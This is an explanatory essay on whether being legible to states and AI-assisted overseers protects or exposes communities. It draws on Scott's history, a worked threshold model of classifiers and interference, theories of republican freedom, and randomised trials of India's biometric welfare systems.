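# Legibility to AI overseers: protection or vulnerability for human communities

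## What does it mean for a community to be readable to a state or an AI system?

Legibility, in political science, is how easily a given outside authority can identify, classify and predict the members of a community. James C. Scott gave the word this sense in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a history of how governments came to know populations too large and scattered for any official to know in person. A village whose register lists every household by fixed surname, with ages, plots and occupations, is highly legible to a tax office in the capital, and much more so than one where people go by nicknames and sell land without paperwork, even if they know one another's business. The opposite of legibility is opacity, which may be deliberate, as when villagers hide from officials, or accidental, as when nobody has ever come to count them.

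Governments have wanted legible populations for centuries. More recently, governments and many firms have begun to use AI systems for part of the work of making people legible. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) mentions systems that decide who receives benefits, and a facial recognition system with more than 30 billion faces that police in the United States use to identify people in photographs. People disagree about whether this exposes them to more or less interference in their lives, and much of the evidence comes from older instruments such as censuses, credit files and police registers. Discussions of those instruments usually start with Scott's account.

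### From local knowledge to records

Before standardisation, people described land, goods and each other in terms that worked locally. A farmer might give the size of a field as the number of cows it could feed. A neighbour would learn more from this than from an area in hectares, because it also reflected the quality of the soil. But a distant official with a thousand fields to assess could do very little with it. Names posed the same difficulty. Scott tells of a Welshman who gave a court his name as a string of ancestors, "John, ap Thomas ap William" and so on ("ap" means "son of"). In his village, this distinguished him from the other Johns. The court knew neither Thomas nor William, so it told him to take a permanent surname, and he ended up with the name of his village.

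Land surveys, censuses, standard measures and permanent surnames all dealt with this problem in roughly the same way. Each replaced a description that needed local knowledge with one that a stranger could use from a distance, and left out whatever the stranger didn't need. In *High Modernism made our world*, an essay written after Scott's death, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) argues that governments and long-distance markets not only viewed society through their categories but then reworked it to fit them better. For example, farmers have to use hectares once taxes, deeds and sales all use them.

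MacIver argues in *Legibility as a relationship* that legibility is a relation between a community and a particular observer, and that it should be measured by how much work the observer must do to understand the community. With weights and measures, each village's bushel was as easy to understand as the next village's, but a government dealing with all the villages at once would have had to translate every one. Two merchants who traded often would settle on a common measure, whereas a merchant dealing with a government adopted the government's, because he needed the government far more than it needed him. So power largely determines who becomes legible to whom, and on MacIver's account marginalised people do most of the adapting. A town that its priest understands easily can still be illegible to the tax office, so statements about legibility mean little unless they specify an observer and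 a purpose.

### Sixty thousand surnames

Scott returned to surnames in a 2002 article with John Tehranian and Jeremy Mathias, *The Production of Legal Identities Proper to States*, whose most striking case is the Spanish Philippines. On 21 November 1849 the governor-general, Narciso Clavería, decreed that every family should have a fixed surname. Many Filipinos had no surname that passed from parent to child. Others had taken saints' names at baptism, so thousands of unrelated people shared a handful of names. Clavería complained that this confused the courts, the treasury and the police, and that priests could not tell whether a couple were too closely related to marry.

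His officials drew up the *Catálogo alfabético de apellidos*, an alphabetical list of about 60,000 surnames. The Philippine Star's *Ten things to know about the Catalogo* (2023) notes that it included words from several languages, some of them indigenous, and that distribution across the islands began only the year after the decree. Provincial governors split up the list and sent each town a few pages. The head of each household chose a name from these, or a local official chose for him, and his children took the same name. Families who could show that they had used a surname for four generations could keep it, unless it was one of the very common ones, such as de la Cruz, that had caused the confusion.

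Because the pages were alphabetical, whole towns ended up with surnames that began with the same letter. In the Bicol region, these letters followed alphabetical order along the coast and up the valleys, starting with A at the provincial capital, so an official could guess where a stranger came from by his surname. To get people to use the new names, Clavería ordered teachers to forbid pupils any other, and priests and officials to reject any petition or deed that did not carry the registered surname. The rule about documents probably had more effect, since few children went to school.

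Some local officials sent in incomplete returns or none. Clavería had told the clerks to record people's previous names, but they seldom did, and officials then struggled to trace property and tax payments from before 1849. The scheme therefore made Filipinos easier to find from that year on but harder to link to earlier records. It also still causes confusion about kinship. Many Filipinos today take a shared surname as a sign that they are related, according to The Philippine Star, when it may show only that two ancestors picked names from the same page.

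### Legibility and disaster

Readers often remember *Seeing Like a State* as a book against legibility. Its argument is narrower than that. Scott wanted to explain why some of the twentieth century's grandest schemes for improving human life ended so badly, among them Soviet collectivisation and the forced resettlement of Tanzanian peasants into planned villages. He thought the worst disasters needed four conditions together:

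- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which is where legibility comes in;
- a high-modernist ideology, meaning great confidence that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state willing and able to use force to carry the design out;
- a civil society too weak to resist.

Legibility supplies the capacity for a large scheme. It does not supply the wish to attempt one, or the force, or the absence of opposition. Scott regarded registers and surveys taken alone as ordinary tools of government, as necessary for vaccinating children as for conscripting soldiers, and he wrote that legibility enlarges what a state can do whether it means "plunder or public welfare". (His later history of upland peoples in Southeast Asia who kept out of reach of states is more openly on the side of opacity.)

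David Laitin, a political scientist at Stanford, objected in a 1999 review that Scott had all of history to choose from and made little effort to look for cases that contradicted his argument. Another reviewer, Russell Hardin of New York University, thought collectivisation failed because it gave farmers bad incentives, in which case better local knowledge would not have saved it. Scott also focused mostly on schemes that failed to achieve their own goals. The four conditions explain less about the great harm a register can do when it works as intended, if it was designed to find and punish the people in it.

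### Measuring how much a state knows

Laitin's complaint about selective cases is one reason to want a quantitative measure of legibility. In a 2017 article, *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity*, Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang proposed one based on how people report their ages in censuses. Where people have no birth certificate and officials never ask for one, many do not know their exact age and give an approximate one, such as 30 or 45, so reported ages cluster on numbers ending in 0 and 5. This clustering mostly disappears where the state has registered births and kept asking for proof of age, for instance at school entry or conscription.

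The Myers index turns the piling-up into a single number. Let *p*₀ to *p*₉ be the percentages of people whose reported age ends in each digit. With no heaping each would be close to 10, so the index adds up the distances from 10 and halves the total:

M = ½ × (|p₀ − 10| + |p₁ − 10| + … + |p₉ − 10|)

If everybody gave an age ending in 0, that digit would be 90 percentage points too high and the other nine would each be 10 points too low, which gives M = 90, the maximum. Suppose instead that 28% of ages end in 0, 18% end in 5, and each of the other eight digits accounts for 6.75%. The distances from 10% are 18, 8 and eight times 3.25, which add up to 52, and M is half of that, 26. This means about a quarter of the population would have to report a different last digit for all ten digits to be equally common.

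Because people die, a population tends to have more 30-year-olds than 39-year-olds, so a count that starts at a round age would find too many ages ending in zero even if everyone reported correctly. The method therefore repeats the calculation over ten overlapping age ranges, from 15–64 up to 24–73, and averages the results, according to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. Lee and Zhang then define legibility as L = 90 − M, so that a higher score means a better-known population. In the example above, L is 64. M tends to be too high in very small populations, which makes them look less legible than they are.

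This proxy is clever but has some obvious weaknesses. Economic historians use the same heaping to measure numeracy, so a country could improve its score by teaching arithmetic without opening a registry office. Coverage is also sparse, with only 345 data points since 1960, and age is a small part of what a state could know about a person. Still, research using other methods supports the broader finding that a state's capacity to gather information contributes to its capacity to raise revenue. *No taxation without informational foundation*, by vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer, reaches this conclusion by combining cross-national statistics with histories of Argentina and Chile.

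Better information can also change who governs a place. *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, observes that rulers who cannot tell what a region produces often leave it to local elites, giving up revenue and control in exchange for some tax. When rulers can check on those elites, they have more reason to replace them with their own agents. Direct rule then makes a census or a tax office worth paying for, which further improves the rulers' information. This could be good or bad for the people of the region, depending on what the local elite was like.

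### Identifying, classifying and predicting

So far "legible" has covered several distinct abilities. Identifying someone means establishing which person they are, so that an official can connect them to an earlier record. Officials could do this with Clavería's surnames, and they can do it better with fingerprints. The European Union's EURODAC database, for example, lets border authorities match a migrant's prints with ones taken before. Classifying means placing a person in a group that the authority treats in a particular way, such as minors, refugees or taxpayers. Predicting means estimating what a person will do, such as whether a borrower will repay.

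An authority can have any of these without the others. A census table without names lets it classify a whole district without identifying anyone. A police officer can use a face match to identify someone in a photograph without being able to predict what that person will do. Törnberg and colleagues describe a pilot programme in which a city used patterns in residents' Google searches about food poisoning symptoms to choose which restaurants to inspect. The inspectors needed a guess about the restaurant, but did not need to know who had been ill.

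Identification and prediction call for different remedies. Removing names from a file makes identification harder but may barely affect prediction. People who think legibility protects usually have prediction in mind, because an official who can tell that someone is harmless has less reason to stop them. People who fear legibility tend to think first of identification, because an official who cannot find a person cannot easily tax or arrest them. Some of the disagreement goes away once each side says which ability it means, but by no means all of it.

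### Categories that nobody wrote

In Scott's cases, an official wrote the categories first and clerks then sorted people into them. Machine learning can instead derive the categories from data about people. A developer gives a neural network (a large web of simple calculating units) many past examples with known outcomes. The network guesses the outcome of each example, and an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights between the units to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the weights encode whatever combinations of features best predicted the outcome. Nobody has to specify these features in advance, and it is often impossible to identify them even after training.

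Törnberg and colleagues describe this as a move from variables to patterns, from rules to associations and from surveys to sensors. A statistical office has to define "occupation" as a category before it can count occupations, while a network can find clusters of similar people that match no predefined category. A benefits office that works by rules can point to the rule a claimant failed to meet, but one that relies on a network can point only to the network's weights. Census-takers ask questions periodically, whereas phones, payments and cameras produce records continuously, often without anyone noticing. Current AI systems can also read letters, case notes and photographs that no earlier registry could have sorted.

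A state may therefore no longer need to simplify a society before it can read it. Fourcade's *Learning Like a State* argues against Scott that, when data is captured everywhere, categories emerge from regularities in the data without prior simplification. A person whom a model has placed in a cluster of likely defaulters may never find out that the cluster exists, whereas Filipinos who were given new surnames in 1850 knew about the change.

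That makes learned categories harder to contest. When officials treat race as a variable, however crudely, people can argue about the definition, forbid its use or organise around it. A network can reach much the same result by combining other features. Amazon left out applicants' gender when it trained a hiring system on past applications, but the system picked it up from subtle cues and marked women down. Törnberg and colleagues conclude that AI "uproots the very foundation of politics" by taking theory out of government.

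That seems too strong, and the paper presents its three shifts as hypotheses about ideal types. Amazon did discover what its system was doing. An outsider who can't interpret the weights can still compare how a system treats men and women, if given access to the results. People also have to choose what the system predicts. They wrote categories such as "successful applicant" and "fraudulent claim", and others can still dispute them. The flattening hasn't entirely gone either. Törnberg and colleagues expect pressure on public offices to redesign their procedures to produce data a machine can analyse, and they cite research on Norway's tax administration, where existing records and legal frameworks made AI hard to introduce. Farrell writes that a language model simplifies the text it learns from but is nothing like a rule, and that it may ease the problems Scott described, worsen them or create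 new ones.

### Overseers, interference and domination

An overseer is anyone or anything that observes a population and can act on it, whether a state, a firm, or an AI system that decides for itself when to act. A demographer who studies census tables and has no power over anyone is not an overseer. Interference is an act by the overseer that changes what a person can do, such as a search, an arrest, a refused loan or a stopped benefit. Collecting a record is not interference under this definition, even if people resent it.

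They may still have good reason to resent it. One such reason is what political philosophers call domination, which is exposure to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other ever uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to revive the idea in *Republicanism* (1997), gives the example of a slave whose kindly master may never interfere with him but could at any time. Domination can increase even as interference decreases. A police force with a full file on every resident might stop fewer people in the street than one that knows nothing about them, yet be able to act against any of them whenever it likes. How far it dominates them depends on what constrains it, such as a court that can refuse a warrant.

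Defenders of legibility argue that an overseer will leave a readable community alone because the community won't surprise it, while critics say such a community is easier to steer, tax and punish.

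## When does an overseer that knows more interfere less?

Both sides can be right about the same overseer. Whether knowing more makes it interfere less depends mostly on what it would have done if it had known nothing. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

Suppose a tax office can hold back someone's refund while it checks their return. Each check costs the office 5 euros in staff time, and a check on a real evader brings in 1,000 euros. On average the office comes out ahead by checking anyone whose probability of being an evader is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. More generally, if a *target* is a person of the kind the overseer wants to act on, the overseer acts when

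p > t, where t = cost of acting ÷ benefit of acting on a real target

Here p is the probability that this particular person is a target, and t is the intervention threshold.

Doctors have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version, in which Pauker and Kassirer asked at what probability of disease a doctor would be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that a doctor may treat for malaria when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. Doctors weigh the side effects for the patient, but a tax office doesn't have to weigh the trouble it causes by holding a refund, so its threshold may be far lower than the one a taxpayer would choose. The overseer also decides whom to target, whether tax evaders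 or members of a banned church.

### Ten thousand people

In a population of 10,000 with 100 targets, the base rate (the share of targets) is 1%. An overseer that knows nothing about individuals must give everyone the same 1% probability of being a target. If each check costs 5 euros and the overseer's threshold for acting is 0.5%, it acts on all 10,000. Raising the cost to 50 euros raises the threshold to 5%, and it acts on no one.

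Suppose the overseer now has a classifier that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 of the 100 targets and 495 of the 9,900 others, or 585 people in total. A flagged person therefore has a 90/585, or 15.4%, probability of being a target. Only 10 targets remain among the 9,415 unflagged people, so the probability for an unflagged person is 0.106%.

Since 15.4% is above both thresholds and 0.106% is below both, the overseer acts on the same 585 people whether its threshold is 0.5% or 5%. Without the classifier, an overseer with the 0.5% threshold would also have acted on the other 9,415 people. An overseer with the 5% threshold would have left everyone alone, but now it acts on 585 people, of whom 495 are false positives (people wrongly flagged as targets).

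People who expect legibility to protect them seem to imagine an overseer like the soldiers at a checkpoint who stop every car because they can't tell which one is dangerous. People who fear legibility imagine something more like a police force that would never search every house in a city for a few banned books, but would search the houses that had them if it knew the addresses. Courts and welfare offices that have adopted risk scores offer a test of which kind of overseer is more common.

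With this classifier, information protects people when the threshold is between 0.106% and the base rate of 1%, and exposes them when it is between 1% and 15.4%. Outside that range the information makes no difference, because the overseer acts on everyone below 0.106% and on no one above 15.4%, not even the people the classifier flags.

### Better classifiers, cheaper action, wider definitions

Suppose a more accurate classifier catches 99% of targets and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It flags about 149 people, two-thirds of whom are targets. The table gives the number of people the overseer acts on at different thresholds.

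| Intervention threshold | No information | Rough classifier (90%, 5%) | Sharp classifier (99%, 0.5%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 149 |
| 0.5% | 10,000 | 585 | 149 |
| 5% | 0 | 585 | 149 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 149 |

If the overseer already acts on the rough classifier's flags, people who are not targets have good reason to want the upgrade, which cuts false positives from 495 to about 50. But if the overseer acts only on flags that are at least 20% likely to be correct, the upgrade exposes 149 people to interference, because only the upgraded classifier's flags are reliable enough to act on. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee less interference, even for people who are not targets.

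The top row shows what happens when acting costs only 1 euro, for example because software can hold a refund and send the letter. The threshold falls to 0.1%, just below the 0.106% probability of an unflagged person, so the rough classifier no longer protects anyone. Its protection depended on the cost of checking people as well as on the information. The sharp classifier still works at this price because its unflagged people have a probability of only about 0.01%. Automation can both lower the cost of acting, which increases interference, and improve prediction, which reduces it.

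An overseer can also widen its definition of a target. If 10% of people now count, the rough classifier flags 900 targets and 450 others, or 1,350 people in total, with no change in its accuracy or in anyone's behaviour. At a threshold of 5%, the overseer acts on all 1,350, up from 585. At 0.5% the result is worse. Unflagged people now have a probability of about 1.2%, so the overseer goes back to acting on all 10,000. (The extra targets would probably be less valuable to catch, which would raise the threshold somewhat.)

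An overseer with no information would now act on everyone, because the 10% base rate is above the 5% threshold, so the classifier spares 8,650 people. Under the wide definition, the same classifier and threshold protect people instead of exposing them as they did under the narrow one, even though more people suffer interference than before.

Many agencies can't act on everyone they would like to. Suppose the tax office has a threshold of 0.5% but only enough staff for 100 checks. If it picks people at random, it will catch about 1 evader and bother 99 others. If it picks 100 of the people flagged by the rough classifier, it will catch about 15 and bother 85. The amount of interference stays at 100 checks, and the information only changes who is checked.

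Errors may also fall unevenly across communities. Suppose the rough classifier wrongly flags 4% of non-targets in a majority of 9,000 people and 14% in a minority of 1,000, perhaps because it learned mostly from the majority's records. Targets are equally common in both groups, and it catches 90% of them in each. There are still 495 false positives overall, but the minority, a tenth of the population, now accounts for 28% of them. A flagged member of the minority has only a 6.1% probability of being a target, compared with 18.5% for a flagged member of the majority. At a threshold of 10%, an overseer that knew both probabilities would leave the minority's flagged members alone, while one that knew only the average of 15.4% would act on them. The minority would do better here if the overseer knew more about it or had no classifier.

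### Why the overseer always wants more information

The overseer gains from the rough classifier at both original thresholds. When a check costs 5 euros, the tax office nets 50,000 euros by checking everybody and 87,075 by checking only flagged people. When a check costs 50 euros, the classifier raises the office's net takings from nothing to 60,750 euros. The gain is larger in the second case, where the classifier exposes people, than in the first, where it protects them. An agency's eagerness to buy a system is therefore very weak evidence of whether the public should welcome it.

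This is an instance of a general result by the statistician David Blackwell. His *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) called one source of data more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can attain with the first any level of risk attainable with the second. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains the easy half of the theorem. Someone with the better source can ignore part of it, or blur it with random errors, until it is equivalent to the worse one, and then decide as before. The harder half is the converse, that if one source is at least as good for every possible decision-maker, there is a way to blur it into the other.

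The tax office's expected gain per person is proportional to p − t if it acts and zero if it doesn't, so if it acts only when p exceeds t, its gain is proportional to max(p − t, 0). A classifier spreads out the values of p but leaves their average at the base rate. With the rough classifier, for example, 5.85% of people at 15.4% and 94.15% at 0.106% average out to 1%. Spreading the values out either raises the average of max(p − t, 0) or leaves it unchanged, because the tax office gains more as p rises above t but gets zero however far p falls below it.

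According to *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953), when there are only two possibilities, such as target and non-target, classifiers can be compared by their two kinds of error. The sharp classifier misses fewer targets and raises fewer false alarms, so every rational overseer will prefer it, whatever the overseer's threshold. A classifier that missed fewer targets but raised more false alarms might suit only some overseers.

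The theorem concerns the decision-maker's interests and guarantees nothing for the people affected by the decision. They may do even worse if someone who wants more interference controls what the decision-maker sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely, when 30% of defendants are guilty. With no evidence she convicts nobody, and with perfect evidence she convicts 30%. A prosecutor who can choose which tests to run, but has to report the results honestly, can get her to convict 60%. He designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Half of the defendants it incriminates are then guilty, which just meets her threshold, so she can't do better than convict them, even though she knows how he designed the investigation.

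The same trick works on the 10,000 people. If the threshold is 5%, a contractor who profits from every intervention could design a test that flags all 100 targets and 1,900 other people. Exactly 5% of those flagged would be targets, so the overseer would be willing to act on all 2,000, compared with 585 under the rough classifier and 100 under perfect information. An advocate for the public could use the trick to reduce interventions. If the threshold is 0.5%, a test that correctly identified 51 targets and flagged nobody else would lower everyone else's probability to 0.49%, and the overseer would leave them alone.

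### How much control a bit of information buys

The threshold model counts acts of interference. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering machines and processes, offers a limit on what an observer can achieve by them. It can measure uncertainty about a system as entropy, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. A controller that makes the system's state more predictable has reduced its entropy. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

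ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

ΔH(closed) is the entropy a controller can remove from a system if it observes the system before acting. ΔH(open) is the most it could remove without observing, and I(X;C) is the number of bits it learns about the system's state by observing. Each bit learned lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example amounts to a switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller that can only flip it or leave it alone. Flipping a random switch gives another random switch, so a controller that can't see the switch achieves nothing. A controller that looks first has one bit of information and can make sure the switch ends up off. But if the controller can also force the switch off whatever its position, it doesn't need to look.

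A curfew is roughly the social equivalent of forcing the switch off, because it makes everyone's whereabouts predictable without any register of who they are. A community that reveals nothing about itself shrinks the information term in the inequality but doesn't change the blind term. Opacity therefore protects a community against tailored control but does so poorly against blunt control, unless the overseer would lose more than it gained by using blunt control.

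The inequality sets only an upper limit, and an overseer may use its information badly or not at all. The number of bits is also a poor guide to what is at stake for people. The rough classifier supplies only about 330 bits across the whole population, but at a threshold of 0.5% this is enough to change how the overseer treats 9,415 people. Touchette and Lloyd's follow-up paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves systems of many interacting parts, and controllers that learn and adapt, for future work. A society under an AI overseer would involve both, so the theorem applies to it only by analogy.

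### Restraint without interference

So far the model has treated people's behaviour as fixed. Suppose instead that people become targets by doing something, such as attending a banned meeting. An overseer that acts on everyone gives nobody a reason to stay away, and neither does one that acts on no one. With the rough classifier, a person who attends has a 90% chance of interference and a person who doesn't has a 5% chance. That gap of 85 percentage points is new at both thresholds, and it gives the overseer a hold over what people do. With the sharp classifier the gap is 98.5 points. A better classifier can therefore reduce interference and increase control at the same time. (If the overseer selects people by ancestry, restraint gains them nothing.)

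The French philosopher Michel Foucault made a similar argument famous in *Discipline & Punish* (1995), a history of the prison first published in French in 1975. The relevant chapter begins with seventeenth-century plague regulations, which confined residents to their houses and assigned an official to watch each street. It then turns to the Panopticon, a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, in which a guard in a central tower could see into every cell but prisoners could not tell when he was looking. Foucault thought its main effect was to make inmates permanently conscious of being visible, which "assures the automatic functioning of power". Prisoners would behave as if they were always being watched, even if the guard looked only occasionally.

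The model gives a similar result. Suppose the threshold is 5% and the 100 people who attend banned meetings learn about the rough classifier. If they all stopped attending, everyone flagged would be innocent, the overseer would stop acting on flags, and some of the 100 would start going again. Attendance settles at about 29 people, because a flagged person then has almost exactly a 5% probability of being a target and the overseer is indifferent between acting and not acting. It needs to act only some of the time. The other 71 people have given up their meetings without any intervention against them, and people outside the group may be avoiding legal gatherings that look similar. A count of interventions would miss both effects. How far real dissidents behave this way is an empirical question, better answered by research into authoritarian states than by a model.

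### The kindly overseer

A wider definition of interference could include some of what the count leaves out. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes in someone's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. On this view, a government that publicises its cameras and the penalty for being caught has already interfered with everyone who wanted to go to the meeting.

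Pettit's main complaint, though, is about domination, which requires no interference and can exist without the dominated person knowing. Someone who discovers years later that another person could have interfered with them at will was dominated all along. But the dominating party must know about its power. An agency that holds old files without realising what they could reveal does not yet dominate anyone through them, but it might begin to when somebody shows it what a new AI system can extract.

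The overseer dominates the 9,415 unflagged people if it can set the threshold and the definition of a target at its own discretion. It leaves them alone at a threshold of 0.5%, but if it lowers the threshold to 0.1%, or counts a tenth of the population as targets, it will act on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who suffers less and less interference as he learns to read his master's moods, though few people would say he is becoming freer. The entry also quotes Joseph Priestley's argument that the power by which Britain could make its lightly governed American colonies pay one penny could also make them pay their last.

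Liberals who define freedom as non-interference reply that the harm lies in actual interference or a real chance of it. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, argue that their view already handles most of these cases, because it counts possible interference in proportion to how likely it would be if the person tried to act. Someone left alone only because she is careful has fewer combinations of actions open to her. She can attend the meeting or keep out of trouble, but not both, so she is less free even if no one ever stops her. On this view, the 71 people who gave up their meetings lost freedom.

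Carter and Shnayderman argue that if the possibility of interference were enough to make someone unfree, nobody would be free, since a stranger with a kitchen knife could stab anyone walking down a street. Pettit can answer that domination requires a power to interfere with impunity, which the stranger lacks. They respond that some group could always take over the state and then do as it liked, so even a well-run republic would leave its citizens unfree. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, deny that their approach is incompatible with considering probability, and want institutions that make non-domination as probable as possible.

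Republicans and defenders of non-interference may not differ much in what they would have a government do. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, accepts that an unused power does not in itself make anyone unfree, but argues that reliably enforced rights plausibly make interference less likely, and that the same rights protect people from domination. Republicans also can't easily dismiss non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes an imaginary community whose rules are public and never arbitrary but regulate life down to the smallest detail. Nobody there is dominated, but most people wouldn't want to live there.

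Liberals seem right that the probability of interference matters, but so does the period over which we assess it. The chance that a mild tax office will act against unflagged people this year may be tiny, but it could be much larger over the decades for which the office keeps their records. A liberal who considers that longer period will worry about many of the same powers as a republican. Suppose two overseers each act on 585 people this year, but one can change its threshold with an internal memo while the other needs a vote in parliament. A republican would say that the people under the first overseer are already less free, while a liberal would first ask how likely the memo is.

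## What does it cost people to be missing from the records?

Offices that audit and arrest people often also pay pensions, enforce wills and ration food, and someone with no record may struggle to get any of these services. The threshold model leaves this out because it treats every act by an overseer as something people would rather avoid. The strongest historical case for legibility as protection comes from England, where ordinary families used the register for their own purposes.

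### A register that paupers could use

In 1538 Thomas Cromwell, who ran the English church for Henry VIII, ordered every parish to record its baptisms, marriages and burials. He wanted to prevent disputes over age, descent and "title of inheritance", and to know who was the king's subject. The historian Simon Szreter argues in *The Right of Registration* (2007) that individuals used the registers to establish their claims to property. A nephew who claimed a cottage, for example, could point to the entries that showed whose son he was. England kept these registers when at most a fifth of men and a tenth of women could read, so Szreter doubts that a register is a luxury poor countries can't afford.

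Laws of 1598 and 1601 then made each parish tax its own property owners to support its poor. Parishes worried that strangers would move in and claim relief, so from 1662 Parliament passed Settlement Acts that set out which parish had to support whom. Local magistrates settled the resulting disputes, sometimes on the evidence of the parish register alone. Szreter thinks property owners would have stopped consenting to the system without such proof. He credits the system with helping to end famine deaths in England by the later seventeenth century, and with letting workers leave home, since they no longer depended on family or a plot of land for security.

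This is plausible, but the argument depends on the relief fund and the magistrates as much as on the register, because a baptism entry alone would not have fed anyone. The entry could also count against a family, because if it proved that one parish had to support them, another parish could send them back there.

In *Registration and Recognition*, an edited collection of historical studies, Breckenridge and Szreter (2012) argue that scholars had concentrated on registration as a means of control and neglected its value to the people registered. In the British Caribbean, for example, officials registered slaves to stop illegal imports, and abolitionists then used the registers in their campaign against slavery itself. Several chapters describe governments that preferred not to know who their subjects were, perhaps because it is harder to refuse a pension to someone whose existence and age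 the state has already certified.

Others gained from keeping people out of the records. In his foreword to the collection, C. A. Bayly mentions landlords in 1850s Bengal whose newspaper opposed registering their tenants. He also notes that colonial governments recorded individuals so patchily that nobody could properly assess how many had died in famines.

*Registration and Recognition* distinguishes registration that recognises people from registration that controls them, and calls on historians to study the first kind. De Vito (2013) objects in a review that the two are usually intertwined. He seems to be right, even about the English parishes. Szreter wants identity records to be the private property of the person they describe, closed to states and firms except for public health research, partly because the Nazis used Dutch records to find Jews. But parish officers had to know where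 a pauper belonged before they would pay, so the Poor Law could have met this standard only if claimants had always produced the evidence themselves.

### Children without a birth record

According to UNICEF's latest global count, *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024), about 77% of the world's children under five have had their births registered. Of the 150 million unregistered children, 90 million live in sub-Saharan Africa, where the registration rate is 51%. More than 50 million others are registered but have no birth certificate. Some countries are catching up quickly. Nigeria has registered more than 14.5 million children in a recent drive, and digital registration operates in over 6,000 of its 8,809 wards, according to allAfrica's *14.5m Children Registered As Nigeria Pushes for Legal Identity for Every Child* (2026).

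UNHCR's *The births of around one fourth of the global population of children* lists problems that a missing birth record can cause. Clinics and schools may turn a child away. An adult may need a birth certificate to get social assistance, a formal job or a passport, to inherit, or to vote. A certificate can also protect people from the state, because an army may conscript an underage boy who can't prove his age.

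It is hard to tell from such lists how much the certificate itself helps. The reasons UNICEF gives for families not registering births include long distances, fees and discrimination, which also keep children out of clinics and schools, so simply comparing registered and unregistered children would probably exaggerate the benefit of registration. Two large randomised trials in India avoid this problem, although they tested fingerprint checks on adults rather than birth records.

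### Fingerprints for wages

In 2010 India began issuing Aadhaar, an identity number that officials can check against a person's fingerprints or irises. By the early 2020s it had issued about 1.3 billion numbers, and for 8% of people Aadhaar was their first identity document. Around 2010, the state of Andhra Pradesh also introduced its own biometric Smartcards for pensions and for a national scheme that guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year.

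The work scheme suffered from a simple fraud. A local official recorded who had turned up to work and also handled the wages, so he could report extra days in a villager's name and keep the money. The villager might never find out. Under the new system, a bank employed someone in the village to check each worker's fingerprints and pay out the cash.

For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state to decide by lottery which of 157 subdistricts, home to 19 million people, would get the cards first. They compared households in the early subdistricts with households in those still waiting. After two years only about half of payments used the cards, and the estimates cover everyone in the early subdistricts, whether or not they had a card.

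Workers received their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner and spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment. Their earnings from the scheme rose by 24% while government spending on it stayed the same, because less money was lost before it reached them. This leakage fell by 12.7 percentage points, from about 31% of spending. Leakage from pensions started much lower and fell by nearly half.

The share of households with work on the scheme rose by 7 percentage points, from 42%, even though officials could now make less from it. Officials could no longer easily claim wages for invented days of labour, so they apparently had to provide more real work to get the money. Outcomes under the new system were at least as good as under the old one at every point in the distribution, from the worst-served households to the best-served. This makes large hidden losses among the poorest unlikely, though some individuals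 may still have lost out. About nine in ten recipients who had used the new system preferred it.

Fingerprints account for only part of this. Payments became quicker even for villagers without a card, as long as their village had switched to the new local paymasters. Leakage fell only among people who had cards. (This breakdown is weaker evidence than the main results, since no lottery decided who enrolled for a card.)

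### Fingerprints for grain

The same researchers ran a second trial in Jharkhand, a less well-governed state, where families buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers. From 2016 the state gave dealers machines that checked customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar. A lottery decided which of 132 administrative blocks got the machines first, and the researchers surveyed over 14,000 households about what they had received.

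*Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2022) reports that fingerprint machines alone achieved very little. Leakage stayed at around 20%. A fingerprint shows that the right customer came to the shop, but the dealer can still hand over less grain than he owes. Customers also made more wasted trips, and the 23% who had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card at the start lost about 10% of their benefits.

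In July 2017 the state also began to use the machines' records to decide how much grain to send each dealer. A dealer entitled to 100 kg who had recorded sales of 70 kg would get 70 kg the next month. The value of grain sent out fell by 31% in the first month. The researchers estimate that, of every 31 rupees saved, about 22 had been lost to leakage and about 9 had been reaching families.

The share of households that received no rice or wheat rose by 10 percentage points, probably in large part because the state cut dealers' new deliveries by the amount of grain they should have had left over from the previous 8 to 10 months. Many dealers had already sold that grain illegally or let it spoil, so they had too little for their customers. After dealers and families complained, the state suspended the policy and later brought back a milder version. All blocks started this second stage at the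 same time, so the evidence comes from comparisons over time, which are less reliable than comparisons between blocks chosen by lottery.

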